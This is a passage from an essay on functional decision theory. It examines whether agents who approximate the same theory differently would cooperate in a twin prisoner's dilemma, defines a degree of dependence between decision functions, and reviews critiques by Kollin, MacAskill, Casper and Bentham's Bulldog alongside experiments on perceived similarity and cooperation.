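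We could instead look for a component that the two processes share, since a decision algorithm is much smaller than a whole mind. Fiona will listen to different music and think about different things on 5 March and 12 March, but this doesn't matter if the part of her that decides whether to go only compares the value of fitness with the trouble of getting it. A friend can predict that she will go without knowing what else will be on her mind. Because a small calculation can recur many times even though a whole mind hardly ever does, FDT can apply to people who are not copies of one another.

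We can find the limits of the component by asking which changes to the rest of her would change her decision. Tiredness is an input to the component if it changes the result of the comparison, but lies outside it if it affects only her choice of music. Which factors count as inputs depends on how she makes decisions. Someone who adopted a simple rule years ago will decide in much the same way every week, while someone who argues with herself afresh each time will bring in yesterday's quarrel and this morning's newspaper, so her way of deciding will vary more. The component is hard to find in a real brain, because with unrestricted mappings one can find almost any computation almost anywhere.

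The level could also be whichever one pays the agent best. If Fiona treats every gym day as special, she ends up with $36,000 from skipping, and if she treats them all alike, she ends up with $1,000,000, so she should treat them alike. This reasoning is circular if she takes the payoff as evidence that her weeks match. In the same way, she could pick a level at which her going to the gym and a billionaire giving her $5,000,000 both count as "making an effort", but that wouldn't make the billionaire any more likely to pay.

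She can avoid the circle by keeping the probability of a match separate from its value, as pragmatic FDT does. Let $m$ be her probability that all her gym days match, and suppose that otherwise she will skip in later weeks whatever she does today. Going gains her $964,000 if the days match and loses her $1,000 if they don't, so she should go if

$$964{,}000\,m > 1{,}000\,(1 - m)$$

which holds when $m$ is above about 0.1%. The payoffs show that even weak evidence of a match would be enough, but she still has to get that evidence from somewhere else.

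Her own future is a special case because how she classifies her gym days helps determine whether they match. They match if she treats them all alike and will continue to do so, but not if she treats each one as special and will continue to do so. Since she is right either way, she may as well choose the view that makes her fit.

But Fiona needs to make the same choice next week. Choosing a level is also a decision, made on a particular date and in a particular mood, so we are back to asking whether this week's choice settles next week's. A written rule or a memory of today's resolution could make next week's choice the same, but these are ordinary effects of what she does today, and Carl can count on them too. FDT gives her a further reason to go only if the two choices match because of something already in place, such as a settled way of classifying her days.

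## Two agents that approximate the same theory differently

Two strangers with no shared habits or history might still both be trying to do what FDT recommends, and a defender of FDT would like them to cooperate for that reason. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), a LessWrong post, Kollin argues that they would defect. He writes mostly about updateless decision theory, but means the argument to cover FDT too.

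Nobody carries out an ideal theory exactly. An agent who accepts FDT can't go through every possible outcome, so she samples a few thousand, guesses some of the probabilities, and uses rules of thumb where planning is too hard. The other player accepts the same theory but has a different amount of computing power and takes different shortcuts. They are then running two different algorithms, and each controls only her own.

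In Kollin's graph, the top node is the ideal theory, which he treats as an enormous table of what to do in every situation. Arrows run from it to a separate node for each agent's approximation, and from there to that agent's act. No arrow connects the two approximations. He admits he has no great argument for putting the ideal above the approximations, but he finds it natural to think of an approximation as the ideal with something done to it, such as adding random noise.

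He uses "logically causes" to mean, very roughly, that one proves the first statement and then uses it to prove the second. Read strictly, this would remove his arrows, because an agent who samples outcomes decides without ever working out the ideal's recommendation. But the ideal still explains why both agents tend to get the right answer, much as the value of π explains why two people who estimate it by different methods both get something near 3.14.

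### The intervention version and the conditional version

Suppose each agent does what the ideal recommends with probability 0.9, and their mistakes are independent. The agent making the decision has not worked out what the ideal recommends, and thinks the recommendation is equally likely to be cooperating or defecting. The payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Under the conditional version of FDT, she treats her own output as evidence. If she cooperates, the ideal probably recommends cooperating, and then the other agent probably cooperates too. The two also match if both have made a mistake, so

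$$P(\text{other cooperates} \mid \text{I cooperate}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If she defects, the same reasoning gives 0.18. Cooperating is worth $820,000, which is $639,000 more than defecting ($180,000 plus $1,000), so she cooperates.

Under the intervention version, she sets the output of her own approximation and traces the arrows downwards, and none of them leads to the other agent. The ideal is still equally likely to recommend either act, so the other agent cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever she does. Cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000, so she defects, by the same calculation as the CDT agent.

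In the conditional version, when she supposes that she defects, she becomes 90% confident that the ideal recommends defecting and 10% confident that she has slipped. In the intervention version, her opinion of the ideal doesn't change, as though her act had no connection with it.

In the 2017 exchange *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, published by MIRI, Soares, who developed FDT at MIRI with Yudkowsky, complains that "best response" usually assumes CDT's idea of a best response. In Kollin's graph, the intervention version relies on that same idea, because it holds the other agent's act fixed exactly as CDT does.

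Kollin thinks this shouldn't surprise anyone, and compares it with an odd form of CDT. A CDT agent who believed that "she" meant every object physically identical to her, regardless of location, would cooperate with a perfect physical copy, because its act would be her act. But painting one of their rooms a slightly different colour would make the two agents different, and she would go back to defecting. FDT replaces physical identity with identity of algorithm, which is less strict because the same algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware. But control still depends on identity, so even a small difference can remove it.

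The conditional version degrades gradually instead. If one agent follows the ideal 99% of the time and the other only 60%, their acts match with probability 0.598, and cooperating still has a $195,000 advantage. If the weaker agent followed the ideal only 50% of the time, its act would carry no information about the ideal, and the stronger agent should defect.

Kollin allows that two agents who approximate the conditional version may fail to cooperate, because they may be too limited to notice how closely their choices are related. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, so an agent short of computing power might look only at what her act causes, which is usually a good substitute, and so act like a CDT agent. He also considers agents that don't start from the ideal. Two developers might each give an AI system a few basic principles and let it improve itself, so that the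 systems approach the ideal only as they become more capable. If the principles differ, the systems' choices may be only weakly related when they meet, which is a problem for both versions.

### Ways to share a node

The simplest defense of the intervention version is that the two agents might use the same approximation. An agent who set her own output would then set the other's too. Because the payoff ratio is a thousand to one, a one-in-a-thousand chance of this is enough for her to cooperate, as it was for the agent who follows pragmatic FDT. Kollin says the chance is too small because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, probably infinitely many. If each agent made ten yes-or-no choices about shortcuts by tossing coins, the chance of a match would indeed fall just short, at 1 in 1,024. But nobody chooses shortcuts that way. Two programs that call the same published routine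 for this part of the calculation match exactly there, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

Kollin credits Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting a more systematic way for the agents to share a node. The agents might approximate the ideal in hard problems and follow it exactly in easy ones, such as those that need less than a certain amount of computing. We can then split the ideal into two tables, one for easy problems and one for hard ones. If the prisoner's dilemma is in the easy table, both agents compute the same function for it, and the intervention version recommends cooperating.

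Kollin answers that both agents would have to split the problems in exactly the same place. If one agent's easy table contains even one situation that the other's lacks, the tables are different functions. An agent with more computing power will count more problems as easy. Giving every situation its own table would remove the dividing line, but he doubts that this is possible if situations vary continuously, and he notes that agents don't have access to every situation in full detail. He also thinks real situations are so messy that most agents will hardly ever do the ideal thing with near certainty.

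His last point is the strongest. His point about mismatched tables assumes that a node stands for a whole table, but the variable in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula stands only for the output on one particular set of inputs, which leaves out what an agent would do in other problems. Solving a bare prisoner's dilemma takes a few additions, so two agents with very different computers can both do it exactly. If an agent who has done so gives the other even a 50% chance of having done the same, cooperating comes out $499,000 ahead in the intervention version.

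But those inputs also include the agent's whole history of observations, as *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out. Two agents who solve the same small game perfectly but remember eating different breakfasts are still at different nodes. Someone has to decide which differences in history to ignore, and the agents have to ignore the same ones, or at least think they probably do.

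There may be conventions for approximating that any sensible agent would adopt without discussion, just as two people who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock. Game theorists call these Schelling points. Kollin accepts that they may exist, but thinks they help the conditional version more. A convention that made the agents agree 95% of the time, without making their algorithms identical, would raise the conditional version's margin for cooperating from $639,000 to $899,000. The intervention version would still favour defecting by $1,000 unless the convention fixed every detail of the calculation.

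Kollin adds that the better-equipped agent would have to give up some accuracy to use the weaker agent's method. She might accept this if she chose her policy as though she didn't know which of the two she was, but he doubts she should want to, since it means ignoring her best estimate.

### Acting as if one were the ideal

The agents don't know exactly what the ideal recommends, but they know that both their approximations depend on it. So an agent could reason as though she were choosing what the ideal recommends. Kollin credits this idea to Lukas Finnveden and calls agents who reason this way "structural".

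In the numerical example, if the ideal recommends cooperating, each agent cooperates with probability 0.9. The value of that is $900,000 from the other's cooperation, plus $100 for the one time in ten that she herself defects by mistake and collects the extra $1,000. If the ideal recommends defecting, the corresponding figures are $100,000 and $900. The same game therefore gives three different results, depending on what the agent supposes:

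| What she supposes | Other cooperates, supposing "cooperate" | Other cooperates, supposing "defect" | Margin for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own output, set by intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 | –$1,000 |
| Her own output, taken as evidence | 0.82 | 0.18 | $639,000 |
| The ideal's output, set by intervention | 0.9 | 0.1 | $799,200 |

Kollin suspects that structural agents only pretend to affect each other, which would make it unclear why they don't defect. He then argues that even if we allow the pretence, it fails. He first considers a case where only one agent is structural. She imagines being the ideal, facing another agent who approximates it. The other agent doesn't imagine being the ideal, and nothing he does with his own approximation affects her, so he defects. The two agents no longer face the same decision.

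If both agents are structural, each imagines being the ideal agent and facing an opponent who mistakenly imagines being the ideal agent too. Such an opponent thinks the game is between two ideal agents, so it cooperates. The ideal agent, knowing this, would defect and collect $1,001,000. Each agent reasons this way about the other, so both defect.

The argument works only if each agent describes its own game differently from its opponent's. If both know that both are structural, each imagines being the ideal facing a structural approximator. They then share one description, so the ideal returns one recommendation, and setting that recommendation changes what both tend to do. Kollin comes close to allowing this in a footnote, where he says that it would require agents to choose as though they didn't know how sophisticated their own reasoning was, and that they may lose some of the benefit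 of being sophisticated. But losing some of that benefit doesn't lead to mutual defection.

His earlier doubt, about whether the effect is real, is harder to answer. Levinstein and Soares do something similar with Murder Lesion, a problem in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but certain to miss. Missing is worth –30, hitting 10 and not shooting 0. Since the lesion can't affect what FDT returns on given inputs, Levinstein and Soares add a separate node for the algorithm the agent actually runs. With probability $y$ that algorithm ignores FDT, and otherwise it does what FDT recommends.

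The agent then intervenes on FDT's node and not on her own algorithm's, and finds that recommending "shoot" is worth

$$(1-y)\,(0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10) = 2 - 2y$$

She should therefore shoot. This shows that FDT's proponents are willing to put an ideal above an imperfect agent and set the ideal's output. But in their version the agent either follows FDT's verdict or has no use for it, whereas Kollin's agents deliberate and reach their verdicts by a process that isn't the ideal one. When such an agent asks how her reasoning should conclude, she is asking about the approximation, and she needs a further reason to think the ideal concludes the same.

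### Nodes as modelling tools

A reader who replied to Kollin's post thinks Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. On this view, an agent adds these nodes to her model of the world only to predict what happens when she makes a decision. Different agents may draw them differently, depending on what they care about, and the history of an agent's software doesn't determine where they go. If an agent finds it useful to give both approximations a single node, with some noise on the arrows, she can do that and cooperate.

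This removes the brittleness, because the agent no longer needs an exact match before drawing an arrow. But three suppositions about the same two agents gave margins between –$1,000 and $799,200, so she needs a way to choose. If a "useful" diagram is one that predicts well, she can check it against a record of past games between similar approximators. Opponents in that record would have cooperated in 82% of the games where the first player did and in 18% of the others, so a model in which the other's act doesn't vary with hers gets the frequencies wrong. "Useful" can't mean having the highest predicted payoff, because then she would draw an arrow from her function to the billionaire's payments.

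A record of termite letters would also show a perfect correlation, between paying and having a termite-free house, but FDT ignores it. The conditional version already predicts accurately what accompanies her acts, so to remain a separate theory, the intervention version needs a reason to draw some of these arrows and leave out others.

### "A close approximation"

Levinstein and Soares allow that the twin may run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm. Kollin objects that he can find no explanation of why that should be enough. He suggests they might mean that two approximators are likely enough to have the same algorithm, but he has already argued that this is very unlikely.

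Levinstein and Soares don't give a theory of similarity between algorithms, but they state a requirement that one would have to meet. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, they write, the outputs of the two algorithms "should still counterfactually covary". They apply this idea broadly. In their version of the story in which Death predicts which city a traveller will flee to, Death may just look her up in an appointment book. They hold that the book's contents depend on her decision procedure as long as the book is reliable, whatever Death knows about her algorithm. But reliability can't be enough, since the predictor who goes by eye colour may be reliable too.

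They suggest in a note that one can partly read such dependencies off the agent's conditional probabilities, but those probabilities don't fully determine the dependencies. In Kollin's example, the two approximations are correlated, and the correlation disappears once we know what the ideal recommends. We would expect this if both approximations depended on the ideal. We would also expect it if the ideal depended on the agent's approximation and the other's approximation depended on the ideal, in which case changing hers would change the other's. The probabilities are the same in both cases. We reject the second because it would be absurd for an ideal theory to depend on one agent's shortcuts, but that judgement doesn't come from the probabilities.

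Kollin's treatment of Newcomb's problem shows when the claim about close approximations holds. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, her simulation is an exact copy, and FDT recommends taking one box. If she models the agent's own approximation with some error, her model depends on that approximation, and FDT still recommends one box. But if she is only a very good psychologist, Kollin thinks it unclear whether the agent's algorithm affects her prediction, and FDT might recommend taking both boxes.

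An approximation of the agent differs from another approximation of a theory that the agent also approximates. If a model of the agent is right 90% of the time, setting the agent's output to "one box" gives the closed box an expected value of $900,000, and the intervention version gets this right without a special theory of similarity. Twins in the prisoner's dilemma usually aren't models of each other. If one player did build her method by copying the other's output and adding noise, an arrow would run from the original to the copy, and Kollin allows that the two approximators might then cooperate. But the arrow runs only one way, so if the copier set her own output separately, she would find that this changes nothing about the original and would have reason to defect.

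### How one function would change if another did

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts that the missing theory of similarity could exist. An agent using FDT must suppose that her function returned a different output and work out whether her brother's would have changed too. Bentham's Bulldog thinks nothing could settle the answer, whether for a brother, an almost exact copy, or two successive versions of one AI model. He concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. This conclusion is too strong for models of the agent herself, where we know how the prediction derives from her output, but it fits Kollin's two approximators well.

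He considers the obvious repair of asking what the agent would expect if she *learned* that her function returned a certain output. He objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT that chooses policies in advance. Suppose that a gene inclines people to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An agent who learns that she is disposed to take one box then has evidence that she lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, even though the prediction doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. One could restrict the evidence to what it shows about other algorithms. But he then imagines an algorithm that scans people for a harmful lesion and makes those who have it both sicker and more inclined to smoke. The restricted theory recommends not smoking, because abstaining is evidence that the scanner found no lesion.

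Kollin and Bentham's Bulldog agree on which theory the repair produces, but one treats it as a reason to give up on FDT and the other as the version of FDT to adopt. Adopting it gives up less than it may seem, because an agent who chooses her policy before any letter arrives handles the termites correctly. If the probability of termites is $t$, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $1{,}000{,}000\,t + 1{,}000\,(1-t)$ dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1{,}000{,}000\,t$ dollars. Her policy is evidence about which letters she will get but not about the termites, so she refuses, as FDT recommends.

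The gene and lesion cases remain, because in them the policy itself is evidence. Kollin relies on the tickle defence. If a lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. If the lesion works without her noticing anything, Kollin doubts that she is making a choice.

The defence can also undermine cooperation. An agent who examines her own reasoning may work out what the ideal recommends, and then her act is no longer evidence about the other agent. In the numerical example, suppose she becomes 99% sure that the ideal recommends cooperating. The other agent cooperates with probability 0.90 if she does and 0.83 if she doesn't, and cooperating is still better by about $65,000. Once she is more than about 99.986% sure, defecting is better. Few agents with limited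 computing power will get that far, but it is awkward that learning enough about the ideal theory would give them a reason to depart from it.

Kocurek thinks several accounts of counterpossibles could serve FDT. Some rank impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours. Others add nodes for necessary truths to causal models, which is close to what FDT already does. Kocurek prefers to treat counterpossible suppositions as changes in what our words mean. To suppose that a function returned something else, we look for a reasonable reinterpretation of the terms that makes the sentence true, then check what else is true under it. He also answers Schwarz's worry that the probabilities would become incoherent. The agent may reinterpret "not" and "and" in her own thinking, but their meanings stay fixed when the theorist uses them to state the laws of probability.

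Kocurek's method gives more than one answer when applied to two approximators. Say that one agent does whatever comes out best in a sample of 100 outcomes, and the other does whatever comes out best in a sample of 10,000. To suppose that the first agent's procedure returned "defect", we can reinterpret "comes out best", which occurs in both descriptions, and then the second procedure's output may change too. Or we can reinterpret "a sample of 100 outcomes", which occurs only in the first description, and then the second procedure's output stays the same. Both reinterpretations look reasonable. Kocurek concedes that what counts as reasonable depends on context and that, in a sense, the problem remains.

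More practically, he suggests letting artificial agents learn, by ordinary machine learning, which graphs earn them the most in typical problems. What they learned would depend on their opponents in training. If an agent's opponents always used the same graph it was currently using, it would do best with a graph that linked the two approximations, because dropping the link would make both sides defect. If its opponents' graphs did not change when its own did, it would earn $1,000 more in every game by leaving the link out.

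## A twin who matches only some of the time

Suppose that an agent's twin runs her decision function in some games and ignores it in others. Before each game, a random device inside the twin determines which, and the agent can't see the result. When the link is on, the twin does whatever her function returns. When it is off, the twin cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, regardless of her function. It was unclear whether any link existed with Kollin's two approximators, but here one certainly exists, and the agent has to decide how much it should affect her choice.

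### How strong the link must be

Let $w$ be the probability that the link is on. If the agent supposes that her function returns "cooperate", the twin cooperates with probability $w + (1-w)q$. If she supposes that it returns "defect", the twin cooperates only when the link is off, which has probability $(1-w)q$. The difference between these is $w$, whatever $q$ is. We can therefore define the degree of dependence for any twin, with or without a random device:

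$$w = P_C - P_D$$

$P_C$ is the probability that the twin cooperates, supposing the agent's function returns "cooperate", and $P_D$ is the probability that he cooperates, supposing it returns "defect". $w$ is 1 for an exact copy, 0 for an unconnected stranger, and –1 for the twin with crossed wires.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 1,000,000 times $P_C$ dollars, and defecting is worth 1,000,000 times $P_D$ plus 1,000. So the agent should cooperate if

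$$1{,}000{,}000\,w > 1{,}000$$

or whenever $w$ is above 0.001. The probability $q$ drops out because defecting brings exactly $1,000 extra whatever the twin does. CDT, EDT and FDT can all use this rule, and they differ only in the value they give to $w$. A CDT agent always sets it to zero, and an EDT agent reads it off her conditional probabilities.

Few games are this generous to cooperators. Write $T$ for the payoff of a lone defector, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for a lone cooperator. With the link on, cooperating gains the agent $R - P$. With it off, cooperating costs her $T - R$ if the twin cooperates and $P - S$ if he defects. She should cooperate if

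$$w\,(R-P) > (1-w)\,\big[\,q\,(T-R) + (1-q)\,(P-S)\,\big]$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an unlinked twin who cooperates half the time, the condition becomes $2w > 1.5(1-w)$, so $w$ must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is 1/3 if the unlinked twin always defects and 1/2 if he always cooperates. It rises with his cooperation rate because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An agent needs a reasonably good estimate of $w$ with these payoffs, whereas with the million-dollar payoffs she can misjudge it badly and still choose correctly.

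People more often talk about the probability $p$ that the twin will make the same choice as the agent. If $p$ is the same whichever choice she makes, then $P_C = p$ and $P_D = 1 - p$, so

$$w = 2p - 1$$

A match rate of 50% therefore means no dependence, since a tossed coin matches her half the time. The threshold of 3/7 corresponds to a match probability of 5/7, and the threshold of 0.001 corresponds to 50.05%. Kollin's approximators, who match 82% of the time, have a $w$ of 0.64 in the conditional version of FDT.

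The formula fails when the match probability differs between the two choices. Suppose two strangers each independently cooperate 95% of the time. They match in 90.5% of games, so the formula gives $w = 0.81$. The correct value is zero, because each cooperates with probability 0.95 whatever the other does. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who trusted the formula would cooperate and earn 2.85 points on average, while defecting would earn 4.8.

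### What "degree" can mean

Two agents can be "the same to a degree" in at least four ways. In one of them, the agent is unsure whether her twin runs her function at all. Suppose she is 90% confident that he is an exact copy and thinks that otherwise he is a stranger who tosses a coin. Then $w$ is 0.9, but it measures only her confidence, because the twin either is the same as her or isn't.

Or she may know that the twin runs her function but that a loose connection replaces its result with a coin toss one time in ten. Here too $w$ is 0.9. If the fault instead reversed the result one time in ten, $w$ would be 0.8.

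In a single game, the agent should make the same choice whether she is unsure of her twin's function or knows that his wiring is noisy. The two cases differ once she sees a mismatch. If she was unsure whether he was an exact copy, she now knows that he is a stranger, because an exact copy can't mismatch, and her $w$ falls to zero. If she knew about the loose connection, she has learned only that it failed this time, and her $w$ stays at 0.9.

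The degree could also mean the share of their reasoning that the two have in common, but this share can differ from $w$. Suppose each player weighs three considerations, each as likely to favour cooperating as defecting, and follows the majority. The players have two of the considerations in common. Half the time these two agree and determine what both players do, and otherwise each player's private consideration decides. The players then share two thirds of their considerations, but $w$ is a half. The gap can be much larger. A twin who runs the agent's program with one added line that reverses the answer shares nearly all of her code but has a $w$ of –1.

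This makes it hard to say what follows from near-perfect copying. Suppose a machine duplicates a person but loses a random 0.001% of her neurons, or about 860,000 of some 86 billion. We can't work out $w$ from that number alone, because it matters whether the missing neurons had any role in the decision. Suppose we then give the same problem to a hundred such copies, and three answer differently from the original. If we assume that the damage would have reversed either answer equally often, $w$ is 0.94. But we can test only the answer she actually gives, so we are guessing how often the damage would have reversed the other answer. The value of 0.94 would also hold only for that kind of choice. Copies who pick at whim in a game for play money might soon choose differently, and still agree almost every time with $1,000,000 at stake.

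Finally, "degree" may mean the correlation between the players' outputs, or how well one player's outputs predict the other's. If both players cooperate equally often overall, the correlation coefficient equals the second player's rate of cooperation when the first cooperates minus the second's rate when the first defects. This kind of degree is the easiest of the four to measure, since it requires no knowledge of how either player works, but it is also the one that a defender of FDT can't simply adopt.

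### The shared gene

Topper discusses a version of the smoking lesion in which a gene takes the lesion's place. He points out that an EDT agent who avoids smoking because of the gene would also have to give up coffee if some gene both made people enjoy coffee and gave them cancer. On his account, CDT and FDT agents both keep most of the world fixed, including their own genes, when they imagine choosing differently.

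We can put the same gene into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two brothers either both carry it or both lack it, and each case is equally likely. Carriers cooperate 90% of the time and non-carriers 10%, because the gene affects the hand that presses the button, not how anyone reasons. One brother's act is then evidence about the other's, with the gene playing the role that the ideal theory played for Kollin's approximators. An EDT agent who knows only these statistics therefore cooperates. An FDT agent defects, because setting his function's output doesn't change either brother's genes, so his $w$ is zero.

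A gene could also work by giving both brothers the same way of reasoning about such games. Then the gene explains why they compute the same function, and the FDT agent should count the dependence. Exact copies have a common cause too, so the presence of one doesn't settle whether to count the dependence. That depends on whether the common cause produces the two acts through the brothers' reasoning or bypasses it, and the match rate is the same either way.

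### Correlations that survive a change of code

In his LessWrong post on dissolving confusion around FDT, Stephen Casper suggests that a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that the predictor relies on correlations that the choice of the agent's source code can't confound. If a designer free to install any program in the agent could choose one that makes the agent's choices and the predictor's guesses no longer match, the correlation doesn't count.

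The test gives the right result for the brothers, because a designer who made one of them always defect would not change the other's gene or behaviour. It also classifies the predictors that MacAskill lists in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. One knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another has painted the transparent box green, knowing that this is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. Either method would fail on a program that ignored colours and national habits, so an agent facing either predictor should take both boxes. MacAskill anticipates this answer and thinks it makes FDT much less appealing, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

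The test works less well for twins, because its result depends on when the designer acts. If she installs the program before the copying, the copy gets it too and the twins still match. If she installs it afterwards, she changes only one twin and they no longer match, even though they computed the same function before. If two programmers independently write the same program, changing the code of one program never changes the other. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators on distant planets, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as dependent. Casper can accept this consequence, since he regards FDT as using CDT to choose source code in advance. But $w$ would then be zero for strangers who arrive at the same reasoning separately, and a measure of degree should most obviously capture their similarity.

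A strict reading of the test also excludes nearly every predictor. Suppose a predictor has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem a hundred times, and fills the closed box if she took only that box in more than half of the games. Casper thinks that observing past behaviour can be enough to make a prediction depend on the agent. But the designer could install a program that takes one box a hundred times and both boxes in game 101. When a critic raised such a predictor, Casper agreed that an agent who may change her strategy from game to game shouldn't regard the prediction as dependent on her. She can even exploit the predictor by taking one box in slightly more than half of the games and both boxes in the rest, which keeps the closed box full and earns her an average of almost $1,000,500 per game.

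So $w$ is 1 if the designer may choose only programs that treat every game alike, but the correlation can fail completely if she may also choose programs that count the games. A value in between requires a probability for each program she might install. If there is a 30% chance that she picks one that counts games and lets its choice in game 101 vary freely, $w$ is 0.7. Casper's phrase "to the extent that" requires probabilities like these, but his test doesn't supply them. For people, it is unclear what the probabilities would be about. One reader objected that FDT ought to apply to humans, who don't control their source code, and Casper answered that they can take up new habits and ways of thinking.

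### A measure that is neither arbitrary nor statistical

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that FDT could have a theory of similarity between algorithms, and he sets two conditions for one. The measure must not depend on extraneous facts, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also must not depend on how well their final decisions correlate, or FDT would again be following the gene. He can understand having some confidence that his twin will cooperate given that he does, but he can't see how there could be a further sharp, "uniquely privileged" fact about a non-statistical connection between their algorithms.

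The twin with the random device shows that both conditions can be met. An engineer could find $w$ by examining the device, without knowing how often the players had agreed in the past or considering their jokes, and could do the same with the loose connection. Where two players share a component, the engineer could override its output in both of them and count how often this changes what both do. That count is a frequency, but it measures the effects of an intervention, and intervening on one brother's reasoning would not change the other brother's gene.

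His doubts are better founded when nobody can identify a shared component. Before the engineer can override anything, somebody has to say which parts of two people's thinking correspond and how much detail to ignore in comparing them. An agent and her actual brother share a language, an upbringing and many opinions, and each way of dividing these up could give a different $w$. The measure is then partly arbitrary, as he predicts.

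However, an agent often doesn't need a precise value of $w$. The advantage of cooperating rises linearly with $w$, so if she is unsure of $w$, she can use its average. If she thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, she uses 0.45, which is just high enough for her to cooperate in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a loop. Someone has been psychologically identical to the agent up to the moment of choice, and then defects. FDT apparently tells the agent to defect as well. But if she defects, the two ran the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they ran different algorithms, so she should have defected. She doesn't need to know what the other person did, because Bentham's Bulldog is asking what she has most objective reason to do. The loop arises if two algorithms count as the same whenever their outputs match. It doesn't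 arise with $w$, because whatever links the two people is in place before either of them chooses, so $w$ has the same value whichever act she considers.

### Sudden changes in advice

MacAskill makes the related objection that FDT's advice changes abruptly where nothing important seems to. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking cases, that makes some people take one box and also determines whether there is money in the closed box. Here FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then adds somebody who inspects the process and fills the box if she sees that it will make the player take only one. He presumes that a follower of FDT will switch to one box, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent. She might be very unsophisticated, or understand only part of what she is doing, and FDT would need a rule for how much understanding is enough.

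A follower of FDT needn't switch. The newcomer is reading a physical trait, like the predictor who goes by eye colour, and the player's function has no more influence on that trait than before, however well the newcomer understands her job. FDT's advice should change only if she starts working out what the player's reasoning will return.

MacAskill gives another series of cases that avoids this reply. The process itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. At some point in the series, FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference to what one ought to do.

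If dependence is all or nothing, the flip is drastic. Suppose that the prediction is right 99% of the time throughout the series, so that $w$ jumps from 0 to 0.98. On one side of the line, taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking two, and on the other it is $979,000 better. If dependence comes in degrees, the change can be gradual. Let the predictor consult a model of the agent's reasoning in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases and the lesion in the rest, with the same accuracy either way. The advantage of taking one box, in dollars, is

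$$980{,}000\,\lambda - 1{,}000$$

This passes through zero when $\lambda$ is about one in 980. The advice still flips there, but the two choices are worth almost the same near that point, so an agent who misplaces the threshold slightly loses very little. Any theory that compares expected values has flips like this. A CDT agent who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 31% and leaves it at home when the chance is 29% isn't unreasonable.

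A single process that slowly grows more complex is harder to grade than a mixture of two methods. Such a process might follow the agent's function in every game with stakes up to some limit, and each new part might raise the limit. For the particular game she faces, $w$ would then jump from 0 to 1 when the limit reached that game's stakes. This jump seems harmless, because tiny physical changes matter when they alter what a system would do. A calculator given room for one more digit can correctly answer a sum that it used to get wrong, and a CDT agent can have excellent reasons to change her mind about pressing a switch because somebody has cut a very thin wire.

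A jump would be troubling if it fell between two processes that would behave alike in all circumstances and differed only in our willingness to call one of them an algorithm. Defining $w$ as $P_C - P_D$ avoids this, provided that both probabilities depend only on how the process would behave. But for a process halfway between a lesion and a model of the agent's mind, no experiment shows how it would behave if her function returned something else. The agent can divide her confidence between the possible answers, and the value of taking one box will then rise smoothly along the series. MacAskill could reply that he was asking what she ought to do given all the facts, and that FDT still has to draw a line even if she is unsure where it falls.

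### Similar strangers in the laboratory

People do seem to take similarity into account in one-shot games. The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed an account of how they do so in 2009, in an article entitled "Friend or foe", and called it subjective expected relative similarity. Each player estimates the probability $p_s$ that the other will make the same choice, and cooperates if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs:

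$$p_s^* = \frac{T-S}{T-S+R-P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7. This is the rule for $w$ when an unlinked twin cooperates half the time. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015), a thesis from the University of Delaware, notes that the theory also predicts an interaction between similarity and the threshold. This makes sense because a small increase in similarity should matter most to a player whom it moves above the threshold.

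Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, tested the theory on 504 students. Two students sat side by side and judged whether each of twelve strings of symbols more likely came from a basketball player's hits and misses or from coin tosses. They could see each other's answers to the last six. They then went to separate cubicles and played a game once, for money. Before learning the result, each marked on a scale how closely the other's thought processes resembled their own.

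Each student played one of eight games. Two were prisoner's dilemmas, three were versions of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and three were versions of the battle of the sexes, a coordination game. The table gives the percentage who cooperated, by the game's threshold and by whether the player's rating was in the lower or upper half of the scale.

| Game | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.61 | Threshold about 0.83 | Low similarity | High similarity |
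|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | – | 73.6 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 64.5 |
| Chicken | 95.2 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 77.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | 80.0 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 44.8 | 62.0 |

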